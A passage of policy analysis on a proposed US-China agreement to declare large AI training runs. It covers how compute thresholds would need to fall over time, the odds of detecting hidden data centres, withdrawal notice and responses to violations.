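Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year, and a developer could then train it without declaring anything.

If the two countries lowered the threshold to a third of its previous level each year, the hidden 10,000-chip site would need only 96 days to reach it after one year, and 32 after two. After about ten months, the site could reach the threshold in less than the 120 days that the secretariat and governments need to respond, so they would be too late even if they discovered the run immediately. To keep the original 289 days, monitors would have to find sites with about 3,300 chips after one year and 1,100 after two, well below the size that satellites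 can reliably detect.

The estimate dates from 2024, and Scher and Thiergart warned that automating AI research could speed up progress. Daley adds that some newer models become more capable without a new training run, by doing more computation when they answer a question. A training threshold is therefore a temporary warning sign, and the countries would have to revise what they monitor.

People disagree about how soon limits on computing would stop working. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another participant thought that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing, in which case limits on chips would slow that progress too. Even good monitoring of large sites would delay superhuman AI only briefly if the critic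 is right, but it could remain useful for years if the other participant is.

A treaty that needed a new Senate vote for every change could not keep pace with the technology. The original text could instead schedule reductions in the threshold, or let the secretariat adjust it within a range that legislators had already approved. Senators might dislike giving up control over the details, but without one of these provisions the limit would soon cover too little.

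### Leaving the agreement and responding to violations

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends that an agreement to cap training last for a fixed initial period, while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limits. It also recommends requiring four months' notice from a country that wants to leave in extraordinary circumstances. This notice period is based on the fastest construction of a leading data centre, and would give members time to stay ahead of an outsider that had begun to build one.

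Notice of withdrawal would give the United States and China less protection from each other, because both already have the chips. A million H100s could complete the example run in about three days. This matters less under Daley's agreement than under a cap, since neither country would have stopped training. A country that left would deprive its rival of future warnings, but its departure would itself be a warning. A declaration agreement is therefore a sensible first promise for a government whose successor may not keep it.

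Daley wants the two countries to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and to have a quick way to challenge suspicious activity. The penalties would increase in stages, perhaps from closer inspection to the loss of access to each other's markets. Cutting the time for confirmation and response from 120 days to 30 would give monitors 259 days to find the 10,000-chip site instead of 169. With the same 10% chance of detection each month, their chance of finding it in time would rise from 44% to about 59%.

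The first evidence of a hidden site would probably be ambiguous. A photograph of cooling equipment does not show what is inside the building, and China could say that it was a cryptocurrency mine. Many Americans might not believe their own government's interpretation, and Chinese officials would have every reason to encourage their doubts. A right to visit within days would help. Baker and colleagues note that other countries can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear inspections. Voters who could not interpret the photograph would still understand that China had turned the inspectors away.
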